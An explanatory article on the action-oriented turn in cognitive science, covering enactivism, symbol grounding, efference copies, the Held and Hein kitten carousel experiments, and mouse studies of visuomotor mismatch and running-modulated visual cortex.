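# The action-oriented turn in cognitive science: why models of the brain need a body and a world

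## What the action-oriented turn claims

For most of the history of cognitive science, the interdisciplinary study of the mind, the dominant theory has treated thinking as a kind of computation. On this theory, the senses deliver data, and the brain uses them to build an internal description of the world, decides what to do based on that description, and sends commands to the muscles. Since about 1990, a number of philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have objected that this theory misunderstands what brains are for. They argue that animals have brains in order to act, and that a theory that brings in action only at the end, to carry out decisions, will also be wrong about perceiving and deciding. Their movement is the action-oriented turn, which its advocates also call the pragmatic turn, a name that recalls the American pragmatist philosophers of a century earlier.

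### Two pictures of the mind

The older picture is the representation-centred view. An internal representation is a state inside an agent that stands for something outside it and that the agent uses as such. For example, a pattern of brain activity might stand for a cup and play a part in planning to pick the cup up. In the strictest version of the view, these states are symbols. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, described a symbol system as a set of physical tokens of arbitrary shape, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, with explicit rules for combining and recombining them. The rules respond only to the tokens' shapes, not their meanings, yet an observer can give the whole system a consistent interpretation. Defenders of the symbolic theory stressed that such a system stays the same whatever it runs on. If that is true of minds, the body matters to the theory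 only as a way of getting data in and orders out.

Roboticists built machines on this plan. Dominey, Prescott and colleagues (2016), in *Implications of Action-Oriented Paradigm Shifts in Cognitive Science*, describe the classical robot as a sense-think-act device: it reads its sensors, updates a model of the world, uses the model to plan, and then moves. Designers treated sensing and acting as simple interfaces and put their effort into thinking. As a result, robots such as the Stanford Cart, which Hans Moravec described in a 1983 paper, were too slow to respond to events in real time. Theories of human vision took a similar approach. For David Marr, perceiving an object meant building a description of it that did not depend on what the perceiver might be about to do.

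The rival picture is the enactive one, in which cognition is a skilled activity of an agent in its world and not the building of inner models. Dominey and nine co-authors, among them philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists, list seven background assumptions that enactive writers share. In plainer words:

1. Cognition is the exercise of know-how in a concrete situation.
2. An agent's world does not lie ready-made, waiting for a description. The agent's own activity gives that world its structure.
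3. Cognition does not happen only in the brain. It emerges in the loop between agent and environment, and the intertwining of the two is part of what cognition is.
4. A state of the system gets its meaning from its role in action, not from a mapping between inner states and outer stimuli.
5. Complex mental functions rest on sensorimotor coordination, the fitting together of movement and sensation.
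6. Minds are embodied and social, whereas classical cognitive science studies a disembodied individual.
7. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of quantities that change together over time, is the natural language for all this.

A defender of internal representations could easily accept several of these claims, such as that complex abilities grow out of simple ones or that dynamical mathematics suits the brain. The main conflict with the classical view is over where cognition happens and what gives a brain state its meaning.

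Dominey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a table that needs clearing. A classical household robot would divide its camera image into regions, try to identify every object, set itself the goal of an empty table, and search through possible sequences of moves until it had a complete plan, all before picking anything up. They think a person would most likely remove whatever was within reach and leave the remaining steps unplanned. The person can see what is left by looking at the table, without keeping a separate record.

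They offer this example as an appeal to intuition. A representation-centred psychologist could reply that the person still has to know that a wine glass breaks and remember where the sink is, and that many people stack the plates before carrying them. The example does show that the job doesn't require a complete model or plan. It is harder to say whether the job requires *some* model, and much of the later dispute is about that question.

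### Where the turn came from

The ideas are older than cognitive science. In work that began in the 1890s, John Dewey treated the organism and its environment as a single unit of explanation. He counted other people as part of that environment, and movement and tool use as part of cognition. In Europe, the phenomenologists Husserl, Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, who studied experience from the first-person point of view, described people as perceiving things in terms of what they can do with them.

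Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch brought the phenomenological strand into cognitive science in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the book that gave the enactive approach its name. At about the same time, roboticists were breaking with the established approach in their own field, most famously Rodney Brooks, whose insect-like machines coupled sensors to motors without a central model of the world. Two decades later, Engel, Maye and colleagues (2013) announced in *Where's the action?* that a pragmatic turn away from the representation-centred framework was under way. The Ernst Strüngmann Forum in Frankfurt discussed the subject for a week in March 2014, and Engel, Friston and Kragic (2016) published the results in *The pragmatic turn*, which includes the chapter by Dominey and colleagues.

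The action-oriented turn is about thirty years old but has been slow to change the field. In *Socializing Sensorimotor Contingencies*, a review from Engel's own group, Lübbert, Göschl and colleagues (2021) admitted that the paradigm had had supporters for years but had only recently begun to make a conspicuous difference.

Psychologists who did not object to representations had also begun, independently, to bring action into their experiments and theories. As a result, "cognition is for action" can mean quite different things depending on who is speaking.

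### Three strengths of claim

The mildest version is the methodological claim that researchers must study action to understand cognition. Firm believers in internal representations can accept this, and many do. Research on attention provides an example. On an older account, people select some stimuli and ignore others because the mind can process only so much input. Dominey and colleagues suggest that selection may instead supply the current action with the information it needs. The limit would then be on how much a person can do at once, for example with only two hands. This proposal changes the explanation of what attention is for, but leaves open whether the brain represents what it attends to.

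A stronger version is that body and action causally influence cognition. In several experiments cited in the forum chapter, merely preparing a movement shifted a person's attention. *The mechanics of embodiment* (Pezzulo, Barsalou and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from arithmetic, which seems to have little to do with the body. People respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right. The effect is weaker in people who start counting on the fingers of the right hand, presumably because they learned to associate small numbers with that side. This explanation is tentative because the people compared already had different counting habits and were not assigned a hand to count on.

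The strongest version is constitutive, meaning that bodily activity is part of cognition itself. Suppose that a person's emotional state affects how they sort faces or words into categories. *Computational Grounded Cognition* (Pezzulo, Barsalou and colleagues, 2013) says that the emotional state is part of the sorting and therefore necessary for it. On the alternative view, the sorting happens in an abstract code, tied to none of the senses, and the emotion only influences it.

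No amount of causal evidence establishes the constitutive claim. An opponent can accept every experiment and reply that cognition consists in an abstract process that context only modulates, or that activity spreads from the centre into the sensory and motor areas. Testing what happens when the bodily part is lost would provide better evidence. Dominey and colleagues derive such a prediction from sensorimotor contingency theory, which holds that perceiving consists in mastery of the regular relations between one's movements and the sensory changes they cause. If the theory is right, people with Parkinson's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, who lose the ability to move normally, should also have deficits in perception and thought. Even a positive result would leave some doubt, because losing something that thought merely depends on can also impair it, as heart failure does.

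Radical enactivists also claim that cognition needs no internal representations. This thesis is distinct from the constitutive claim, though people often conflate the two. Pezzulo and colleagues, for example, hold that bodily processes constitute cognition but still accept representations, which they take to be partial re-enactments of seeing, moving and feeling rather than the abstract symbols of classical theory. A case study could therefore support one thesis and have no bearing on the other, or even count against it.

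The forum did not settle which version of the turn its members were defending. Dominey and colleagues ask whether the turn is a new paradigm in Thomas Kuhn's sense, meaning a shared body of theories, concepts and methods that replaces an older one once too many results do not fit. They find it difficult to argue that it is *one* paradigm, and instead see several related ones with a common emphasis on action. They place the turn in the overlap between classical representationalism and strong enactivism, and leave open whether strong enactivism or some hybrid will prevail. The disagreement is visible in their chapter. One passage explains how a population of neurons clearly represents the value of a movement parameter that is hard to read from any single neuron. The next part proposes that neuroscientists might stop thinking of neural states as "encoding" objects and events.

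This makes "the turn" as a whole nearly impossible to test, since hardly anyone would deny its mildest version and its strongest has several forms. Two narrower claims are easier to test. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, conclude that cognitive scientists need to study whole behaving systems and not passive subjects in brain scanners. They also conclude that robots give computational models of the brain a grounding they need, because a robot comes with the coupling of brain, body and environment. In this coupling, the brain moves the body, the movement changes the world or the view of it, and the change alters what the brain receives. Hoffmann and Pfeifer also hold the constitutive view, that embodiment (an agent's shape, materials, sensors and motors) is constitutive of any form of cognition, but one can test their two conclusions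 without settling whether that view is correct.

### Why a passive subject might mislead

The demand for whole behaving systems rests on the difference between closed and open loops. In a closed loop, the subject's own actions determine what it senses next. A person looking for keys, for example, turns their head and so changes what falls on the retina. In an open loop, the experimenter determines what the subject senses, for example by showing pictures to someone lying still. Dominey and colleagues complain that classic sensory neuroscience is almost entirely open-loop. At best, subjects report what they passively sensed, and at worst, they are under anaesthesia and cannot affect what they sense. Closed-loop experiments are difficult in practice because, in most brain-recording methods, movement spoils the signal or the apparatus prevents the subject from moving.

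Closing the loop between sensing and acting changes the input a brain receives as well as how the brain uses it. Hoffmann and Pfeifer cite an experiment by Max Lungarella and Olaf Sporns with a movable camera and a red ball. The entropy of the image (a measure of its statistical disorder) was lower when the camera tracked the ball than when the two moved independently, because tracking kept the ball in the middle of the picture. The camera's movements therefore partly organised the data before any processing began.

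Moving also creates a problem that a passive subject never has to solve. When a fly turns, the scene slides across its eyes just as it would if the world had turned. A reflex called the optokinetic response makes flies turn with a sliding scene, which steadies their gaze. This reflex should counteract the fly's own turns, but it doesn't. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the nervous system uses an efference copy, an internal copy of the motor command, to subtract the sensory change that the command should produce, so that any remaining change must come from outside.

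Their test, which *A History of Corollary Discharge* recounts, was to rotate a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, so that the image flowed the wrong way horizontally. Once such a fly began to turn, in either direction, it kept circling. Suppose a normal turn produces an image flow of *v*. In an intact fly, the copy predicts *v*, the eyes detect *v*, and the difference is zero. With the head rotated, the eyes detect −*v*, the difference is −2*v*, and the reflex responds as if the scene were sliding in the direction of the turn. It drives the fly further round, which produces more reversed flow and keeps the reflex going. If the fly's nervous system only switched the reflex off during voluntary movement, reversing the image should not have caused the circling.

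Neuroscientists now often prefer the broader term corollary discharge, because the signals arise at many levels of the motor system and need not be literal copies. Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, report that researchers have found them across the animal kingdom. In crickets, physiologists have recorded from a single neuron that dampens the animal's hearing while it chirps. In humans the evidence is mostly indirect and comes largely from a task in which people repeat a syllable such as "ah". Their auditory cortex responds less to the sound as they speak than when they later listen to a recording of it. The response is not reduced in this way if experimenters distort the voice in real time. So the signal seems to carry a prediction of how the voice should sound, not just information that the person is speaking.

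The cortex responds differently to the same sound depending on whether the subject made it, which is direct evidence for the methodological claim. Researchers who only play sounds to people lying still will measure the response to listening accurately, but they won't discover that the response differs when people make the sounds themselves.

A mechanism that predicts the sensory result of a motor command is a forward model. In symbols, it computes

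ŝ(t+1) = F(s(t), m(t)),

where s(t) is what the agent senses now, m(t) is the motor command (supplied by the efference copy) and ŝ(t+1) is the sensation it should expect next. Hoffmann and Pfeifer's example is a cup. An agent can learn that, given a certain visual pattern, a certain reach-and-grasp command leads to the feeling of a cup in the hand. The knowledge belongs to a particular body. Give the agent an arm of a different shape with different muscles, and the same command no longer ends in a grasp.

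Forward models also suggest how acting could lead to thinking. An agent that can run the prediction without sending the command to its muscles can try out a move before making it, and some theorists think this is where cognition proper begins. This view is hard to reconcile with the radical wing of the turn, because a forward model looks much like an internal representation.

### What it means to ground a model

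Hoffmann and Pfeifer's claim about robots depends on the word "grounding", which Harnad had already used for a problem about meaning, the symbol grounding problem. Harnad argued that a purely symbolic mind would be like someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry would lead only to more meaningless marks. The system's symbols would mean something to the people who read them, as the words in a book do, but nothing to the system itself.

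The standard reply was to connect the system to the world through cameras and other peripherals. Harnad thought this underestimated the difficulty, since picking out the things that symbols refer to is nearly the whole problem of cognition. He proposed grounding symbols in the senses. A mind forms analog copies of the patterns that horses cast on the retina, which let it tell one horse from another. It then extracts the features that reliably distinguish horses from everything they might be confused with, and attaches the name "horse" to the result. Further symbols can be built from the grounded ones through descriptions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad directed the problem only at symbolic AI and hoped that neural networks would be part of the solution.

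Grounding a *model*, by contrast, means giving a model of the brain inputs and outputs that pass through a body and an environment, so that the model has to produce behaviour. For example, a simulated nerve circuit for walking can run on a computer by itself. It then receives whatever input the modeller chooses and produces a rhythm, and the modeller judges whether the rhythm looks like walking. In a robot with legs, the circuit's output moves the legs, the floor pushes back, sensors feed the result back to the circuit, and the robot either walks or falls over.

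This involves no symbols, and nothing in the circuit needs to mean anything. A system can easily have one kind of grounding without the other. A stationary camera with a good horse detector would partly satisfy Harnad's proposal without ever acting, while a walking robot may contain nothing that stands for a horse or anything else. Harnad even set the brain aside, arguing that it was premature to demand brainlike theories when nobody could yet explain a lifesize piece of behaviour. Both ideas reflect a suspicion of outside help. In Harnad's problem the human reader supplies the meaning that the symbols lack, and in an ungrounded brain model the modeller supplies the missing body and world.

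Hoffmann and Pfeifer give several reasons for preferring a robot. Building one forces researchers to make their theory explicit and complete, because a vague part will not run. The experimenter can change the body at will, which no one can do with an infant, and can read every internal variable. A robot is also subject to real physics, whereas a simulation includes only the physics that someone thought to program. They acknowledge that even the most humanlike robots have few muscles, sparse touch sensors and no sense of pain, so the body a robot gives a brain model may differ from the animal's in ways that matter.

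Their wording is also stronger than these reasons support. They call the grounding "necessary" and the coupling "indispensable", but the reasons show only that robots are useful. The stronger claim would fail if models without bodies explained behaviour just as well. Their preference for robots would be unjustified if a simulated body in a simulated world were enough.

At the end of their chapter, Hoffmann and Pfeifer also report an objection from the opposite direction. Enactive theorists such as Ezequiel Di Paolo doubt that a closed loop is enough. An animal has something at stake because it dies if it gets things badly wrong, and on their account this is why events mean anything to it. A robot that avoids obstacles has nothing at stake unless someone arranges it. Di Paolo suggests making the robot's continued working depend on its own behaviour, so that it can run its battery flat or overheat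 its electronics and stop for good. Hoffmann and Pfeifer expect that research on such robots will most likely produce nothing useful in the short term.

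## Kittens and mice raised without control over what they see

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment that broke the loop between acting and sensing while leaving the sensations almost unchanged. Two kittens were placed at opposite ends of a bar that turned around a post inside a striped drum. One wore a harness and could walk. The other rode in a small gondola, and a linkage passed the first kitten's movements on to it, so both saw much the same stripes slide past. The kitten in the gondola could turn its head and shift its paws, but nothing it did moved the gondola.

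Held and Hein used ten pairs. They kept eight of them in darkness until the active kitten was strong enough to pull the gondola, at eight to twelve weeks old. The other two pairs had already spent three hours a day, from the second to the tenth week of life, looking at the laboratory from a holder that kept them from walking. All the kittens then had three hours a day in the carousel and otherwise lived in the dark with their mothers and littermates. Held later put the average time in the carousel at about 30 hours. (Some retellings give eight weeks, perhaps by confusion with the time that two of the pairs spent in the holder.)

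The experimenters ran three main tests. They lowered each kitten towards the edge of a table to see whether it stretched out its forepaws before touching, as a normal kitten does. They moved an object quickly towards its face to see whether it blinked. They also set it on the visual cliff, a board laid across a sheet of glass, with a patterned surface just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. The active kittens put out their paws, blinked, and always stepped down on the shallow side. The passive kittens didn't put out their paws or blink, and they chose the two sides about equally often.

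The passive kittens could see. Their pupils contracted in bright light, their eyes followed moving objects, and they placed their paws correctly once they felt the table. Held and Hein then let the dark-reared passive kittens run free in a lit room. After two days these kittens also put out their paws and avoided the deep side.

Held and Hein concluded that a kitten must see the results of its own movements if it is to learn to guide them by sight. Varela, Thompson and Rosch, who made the experiment famous among enactivists, went further and took it to support the view that animals see objects through the visual guidance of action rather than by extracting features from an image. But every test required a movement, so a kitten that saw the drop perfectly well but could not use what it saw to guide its legs would also have failed.

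### Other explanations for the deficit

Lack of exercise is a poor explanation for the passive kittens' failures, because they could walk about in their dark cages for most of the day and their legs responded normally to touch. Stress or ill health is harder to rule out by comparing two different animals, so in 1970 Hein, Held and Gower tested both conditions in the same kitten. Each kitten walked with only one eye open and rode with only the other open. When it later used the eye that had been open while it walked, it put out its paws and avoided the deep side. With the other eye it failed both tests, whereas a weak or sickly kitten should have failed with either eye.

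In another experiment in the same series, kittens that first rode and only later walked needed significantly more hours to learn to put out their paws than kittens that had always walked. Riding therefore seems to have done some harm. A kitten that moves its head and legs while the scene moves past for unrelated reasons may learn that its movements have nothing to do with what it sees. If so, the carousel gave the passive kitten misleading experience as well as depriving it of useful experience.

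Inattention is the most serious rival explanation. The one-eye experiment doesn't rule it out, because a kitten may have paid less attention whenever it was riding. In 1988 Richard Walk, who had devised the visual cliff with Eleanor Gibson, and his colleagues tested this idea. Some of their kittens could not walk but could watch toy cars race round a track. Others rode in a go-cart they could start by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to interest them did not.

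The go-cart kittens had some control over what they saw, so they are weak evidence against Held and Hein. The kittens watching the cars are better evidence because, like the original passengers, they controlled only their heads and eyes. If this result is right, a kitten does not need to walk in order to learn to avoid a cliff. Other researchers also had trouble replicating the carousel result.

Attention explains less well why the deficits were so specific. In 1967 Hein and Held raised kittens that could walk around in the light but could not see their own paws. Lowered towards a surface, these kittens stretched out their forelegs but could not aim them, although they used sight normally to steer while walking. When the experimenters later let kittens see their forelegs through one eye only, the kittens could aim with that eye and not with the other. But the kittens that could not aim had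 lacked any sight of their paws, not just control over it. The whole series therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one usually drawn from the carousel. Vision comes to guide movement piecemeal, one kind of movement and even one eye at a time, through experience in which the movement and the sight occur together.

### Measuring a mismatch in the mouse brain

Held and Hein could observe only behaviour. In 2012 Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener reported that some neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, became active when the scene stopped matching the animal's running. *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry*, a 2024 review, describes the set-up. A mouse runs on a ball in front of a curved screen, and the ball's rotation moves the mouse along a virtual tunnel. If the tunnel suddenly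 freezes while the mouse is still running, activity surges in some neurons, and the surge grows with the difference between the visual flow that the running should produce and the slower flow on the screen.

This resembles the subtraction that von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed for the fly. If the prediction comes from experience, an animal that has never controlled its visual flow should not have learned it. Attinger, Bo Wang and Keller first published a test of this idea in 2017, using a virtual-reality version of the kitten carousel. Attinger (2018) describes the test in *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex*.

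The mice lived in darkness from birth. From the age of 32 days, they had six two-hour sessions in the light, in pairs, over twelve days. Both mice in a pair ran on treadmills with their heads fixed, but only the coupled mouse's running controlled the visual flow on both animals' screens. Its uncoupled partner saw the same flow whatever it did. The two groups ran about equally, so this experiment controlled for exercise better than the gondola experiment did.

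To measure mismatch responses, the researchers then gave each mouse a closed-loop session of about eight minutes, in which its running moved the corridor, and froze the corridor for one second at random moments. Next they replayed the recorded flow, freezes included, with no connection to the animal's running, and kept only the replayed freezes that occurred while the mouse was standing still. Throughout, a microscope recorded the brightness of a protein that glows when a neuron is active. The picture freezes identically in both cases, so a neuron that responds only to the closed-loop freeze cannot be responding to the picture alone.

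In nine coupled mice, 865 of 2,259 excitatory neurons (38%) responded to the closed-loop freeze, compared with 425 of 2,104 (20%) in nine uncoupled mice. As a population, the neurons of the coupled mice did not respond to the replayed freeze, whereas those of the uncoupled mice responded about as much to it as to the closed-loop one. Widmer (2022) calls mismatch responses "absent" in mice raised without coupling, but many of these mice's neurons still responded when the picture stopped, and their responses depended little on whether the mouse was running.

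Both groups had the signals needed for a mismatch response. Their visual cortex reacted similarly when a mouse started to run or when a replayed flow began, but the two signals combined differently. In coupled mice, visual flow tended to suppress the neurons that running excited, whereas in uncoupled mice, running and flow tended to change a neuron's activity in the same direction. A third group, which never saw light during training, also had small mismatch responses, so misleading experience cannot be the whole explanation in mice.

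Attinger accounts for the response with a simple balance. In simplified form, a mismatch neuron receives

input = αR − βV,

where R is running speed, V is the speed of the visual flow, and α and β are positive weights. With the right weights the two terms cancel while the mouse runs through a normally moving corridor. When the corridor freezes, V drops to zero and αR is left to excite the neuron. On this account, coupled experience sets the weights.

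Direct interventions support the subtraction. The inhibition seems to come from somatostatin interneurons, a class of inhibitory cell that visual flow strongly activates. In normally raised mice, activating these cells with light during a freeze abolished the mismatch response, and silencing them enlarged it. The model also predicts that shifting their activity for a long period in *either* direction should weaken the response, because it upsets the balance, and drugs that shifted it did weaken the response. The account is still far from complete. A version of the model with simulated spikes explained on average only 6% of the variance in a neuron's activity, compared with 3% for running alone and 2% for visual flow alone.

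The mice recovered, as the kittens had. After several days of normal light and movement, the two groups of mice had similar mismatch responses. The uncoupled mice's responses had grown, but the coupled mice's had also shrunk, perhaps because their training had covered little besides running forwards and had given that movement too much weight.

The mouse study reports no failure like that of the passive kittens on the cliff. Mice from both groups learned to steer through a virtual environment in six one-hour sessions, and to report a mismatch in three to five sessions. But these tasks gave the uncoupled mice the coupling they had been missing, so the tasks could show little about what those mice lacked beforehand. The clearest difference in the animals' reactions was that a mismatch widened the pupils of coupled mice more than those of uncoupled mice. The idea that the altered neurons cause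 clumsy behaviour therefore remains a plausible guess.

### Prediction error or visual preference

A weakness of the comparison between closed-loop and replayed freezes is that two things change at once. In the closed loop, the mouse controls the flow and is also running, and running by itself amplifies many responses in the visual cortex. A neuron that responds best to stationary patterns would react when a moving pattern stops, and more strongly in a running mouse, without predicting anything.

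Muzzu and Saleem (2021), in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, tested this possibility with patterns the mouse never controlled. Striped gratings drifted in one of eight directions, and in a random quarter of trials they stopped for a second. Of 1,019 recorded neurons, 615 reacted reliably to the stop, 345 of them by firing more, and these responses were larger during running. If the neurons were comparing the scene with a prediction based on running, they should react most to stops when the pattern has been moving from front to back, as the world does for a running mouse. Muzzu and Saleem found no such bias. The neurons that fired more at a stop mostly responded more to stationary gratings than to drifting ones anyway, and earlier exposure to the drifting gratings did not change how common these neurons were.

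About 13% of the neurons would have met the 2012 criteria for mismatch neurons, which required a neuron to fire more when the flow stopped and to respond at least twice as strongly if the mouse was running. This was a serious problem for the prediction-error interpretation, because published estimates based on such comparisons were in the same range.

Vasilevskaya, Widmer, Keller and Jordan replied in 2023 by going back to the recordings from the coupled and uncoupled mice. They added the missing comparison, a replayed freeze that happened to occur while the mouse was running. Muzzu and Saleem (2023), in *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex*, set out why this matters. The old measure was the response when running in the closed loop minus the response when standing still during the replay. It splits into two parts:

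(closed loop, running − replay, standing) = (closed loop, running − replay, running) + (replay, running − replay, standing).

The last bracket is what running adds to an ordinary visual response. Only the first bracket on the right isolates the effect of control. This first bracket was clearly above zero in the coupled mice and close to zero in the uncoupled mice. Muzzu and Saleem accepted the result in the coupled mice as a convincing demonstration for the population of neurons as a whole. The stricter measure therefore makes the rearing result more convincing, because coupled experience changes the part of the response that visual preference cannot explain.

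The usual estimate that about 10% of neurons are mismatch neurons comes from the old measure, and Muzzu and Saleem expect the true share to be smaller. They also point out that nobody had yet applied the stricter test to individual neurons, or to mice raised normally.

Newer results mostly favour some kind of prediction error, but don't settle where the brain computes it. In *Experience shapes chandelier cell function and structure in the visual cortex* (2024), neurons that responded little to visual stimuli reacted more strongly to a mismatch than visually responsive neurons did. This counts somewhat against the visual-preference account, although neurons suppressed by moving patterns might also rebound when the patterns stop. *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex* (2025) found no measurable response in the auditory cortex when visual flow froze, so the signal is not just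 a brain-wide startle.

The phenomenon also appears in people. In *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller (2026) recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes while volunteers walked around a virtual corridor. Every 10 to 15 seconds, the view froze for half a second. One participant reported, "The world suddenly flew forward!" A strong response peaked over the back of the head after 180 milliseconds, and it was much smaller when participants sat and watched a replay. Reversing the order of the sessions did not remove the difference, and participants' eye movements changed too late to explain it.

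But people walked in one condition and sat in the other, so this experiment has the same confound as before. Solyga and colleagues answer that when the view jumped forward and began to move again, the brain responded about equally in both conditions, which it should not have done if walking simply amplified vision. That is a good argument against uniform amplification, but a weaker one against amplification that acts mainly on responses to still images. Showing people a replay as they walk would be a more direct test.

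Researchers also disagree about which neurons make the prediction. The mouse work places the error signal in layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex. *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* (2025) proposes instead that neurons in this layer make the prediction, and that the brain compares it with the actual input in the deeper layer 5. *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, a 2026 review, describes conflicting findings on the roles of the layers, among other issues, and proposes recordings in both mice and primates to resolve the conflicts.

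### From growing up to being grown up

*Acting Up* (Pezzulo, Vosgerau and colleagues, 2016) describes an action-based view on which an organism can know its environment only through action. The rearing studies support a weaker, causal claim, that an animal needs experience of controlling what it sees to develop normal visual guidance of movement and normal mismatch responses. Given what Walk found, this claim is better supported for mismatch responses than for behaviour on the visual cliff. It does not establish what perception consists of in an adult animal. By analogy, a person may need years of conversation to learn a language and still be able to understand a recorded voice without replying.

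Before working with kittens, Held and Hein tested adults in a 1958 experiment with prisms that shifted the view sideways. The adults learned to correct their aim when they moved their own hand, but not when an experimenter moved it for them. Several laboratories later found as much correction with passive movement, and some found correction with no movement at all. By the late 1970s, researchers generally believed that moving oneself helps adults adapt but is not essential.

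An enactivist can reply that no subject in these experiments was fully passive. The kittens in the gondola could turn their heads, and people watching a replay still direct their attention, which are both actions on a broad enough definition. That may be true, but if both groups count as active, comparing walkers with passengers cannot test the constitutive claim.

The mismatch neurons also create a difficulty for enactivists who reject internal representations. If the prediction-error reading is correct, the visual cortex receives a signal about the visual flow that the animal's running should produce and compares it with the flow that arrives. The animal acquires this ability by acting in a closed loop, as one would expect on the action-oriented view, but the ability looks very much like a forward model.

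## Brains recorded at rest and in motion

The kittens and mice in the carousels were still young, so what they lacked may matter only during development. Dominey and colleagues argue that action is constitutive of how the adult brain works too, and their criticism of open-loop experiments is mainly about adults. Neuroscientists have used decades of such experiments to map what each part of the visual cortex does. If the criticism is justified, some of that map should change when animals move.

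According to the forum chapter, open-loop experiments encouraged researchers to draw static maps that assign each neuron a single function. Dominey and colleagues think that each neuron instead carries a little information about many things, and that its effect on other neurons is weak and probably depends on context. An experiment that keeps the context constant cannot reveal this dependence.

Some proponents of the action-oriented turn ask for six changes of method. Experimenters should let subjects explore, for example by looking around freely or handling objects, and they need better equipment for tracking what one or several people are doing. They also need ways to record brain activity while a subject moves, which is difficult with electroencephalography (EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp), magnetoencephalography (MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields) and functional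 magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI, which follows changes in blood oxygen). They should measure muscle activity, forces, heart rate and breathing alongside brain activity, and develop statistics that relate behaviour to large, scattered populations of neurons. Finally, they need technology such as virtual reality to alter the sensory result of a movement.

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues also argue that researchers should analyse the task and the behaviour carefully, in most cases before they turn to the neurons. They object to the belief that better tools for switching neurons on and off will be enough to explain behaviour. Such tools can show that certain neurons are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, but not which steps the behaviour consists of, so the experimenter may still not know what the neurons contribute.

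Both enactivists and their opponents can welcome this advice. David Marr, whose theory of vision advocates of the turn often criticise, compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. An experimenter can also analyse behaviour carefully while the subject sits still and presses a button. The case against studying passive subjects therefore needs evidence that movement changes what the brain does.

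### What running does to a mouse's vision

Researchers used to study vision mostly in anaesthetised rodents. For *Modulation of Visual Responses by Behavioral State in Mouse Visual Cortex* (2010), Cristopher Niell and Michael Stryker recorded from awake mice instead. A clamp kept each mouse's head still, but the animal could run on a ball that turned freely beneath it. When a mouse went from standing to running, most neurons in its primary visual cortex (V1) more than doubled their firing in response to visual stimuli, while their firing without a stimulus did not change.

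No experiment on unconscious mice could have found this. But Niell and Stryker also found that running did not change what the neurons were selective for, and that their preferences were similar to those that earlier researchers had measured under anaesthesia. In symbols, if r(s) is a neuron's response to stimulus s, then roughly

r_running(s) = g × r_still(s),

where the gain g is greater than 2 for most neurons and is the same for every stimulus. On this account, the old maps were right about which stimuli each neuron prefers and wrong only about how strongly it responds.

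Later work complicates this account. Mayer and Młynarski (2026), in *Subunit-specific behavioral modulation of sensory tuning in the visual cortex*, found that running can change a neuron's response to some stimuli more than to others, so g depends on s and the neuron's preferences do change. Stronger responses are also not the same as better vision. *Reduced neural activity but improved coding in rodent higher-order visual cortex* (2022) compared six visual areas and found that, in areas beyond V1, neurons could carry more accurate information about the stimulus during running even though they were less active.

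Niell and Stryker saw no increase in responses in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eyes and the cortex, and concluded that the effect did not begin in the eye. But in recordings from 16 mice, *Locomotion modulates specific functional cell types in the mouse visual thalamus* (2018) found that running did change responses in the relay. *Walking humans and running mice*, a 2023 review, lists effects at every stage from the retina's output onwards.

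Researchers understand part of the mechanism in the cortex. Running activates a class of inhibitory cells called VIP neurons, largely through signals from the basal forebrain, a region that helps regulate arousal. Activating these cells with light in a stationary mouse increases its visual responses, much as running does, and destroying them abolishes the effect of running. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that vision requires a moving body, because a signal that normally accompanies running is enough to increase the responses, even in a stationary animal.

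### Fidgeting during a task

Even a mouse that isn't running is seldom still. With its head clamped, it can twitch its whiskers, sniff, and stretch its hind legs. Experimenters have usually ignored such movements and averaged their recordings over many trials. If the movements are rare or happen at random times, averaging should remove their effects.

Musall, Kaufman and colleagues tested this assumption in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements* (2019). Eleven mice learned to grab a pair of handles to start a trial. They then saw flashes or heard clicks on one side, waited one second, and licked a spout on the same side to get water. Cameras and other sensors recorded the animals' movements while a microscope measured activity across the upper surface of the cortex.

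The researchers then built a statistical model that predicted this activity from three groups of variables. One described the task, including the stimulus and the animal's choice. Another described the movements that the task required, namely grabbing and licking. The last described uninstructed movements, everything else the mouse did. To find out what a group contributed that the others could not supply, they scrambled its values in time and measured the loss of predictive power:

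unique contribution = R²(full model) − R²(model with that group scrambled),

where R² is the share of the variance in brain activity that a model predicts in data it has not seen. They repeated the analysis on more than 13,000 single neurons in ten mice.

| Variables in the model | Cortex-wide, alone | Cortex-wide, unique | Single neurons, alone | Single neurons, unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 17.6% | 2.9% | 12.3% | 1.8% |
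| Instructed movements | 17.3% | 3.6% | 10.7% | 1.2% |
| Uninstructed movements | 38.3% | 17.8% | 32.6% | 21.2% |
| All together | 41.2% | – | 37.0% | – |

The figure for each group alone is much higher than its unique contribution because the groups overlap. Mice tend to fidget at particular moments in a trial, so uninstructed movements could account for about 83% of what the task variables predicted. Averaging across trials doesn't solve this problem, because if a mouse shifts its legs at the same point in every trial, the movement will appear in the average and may look like part of a decision.

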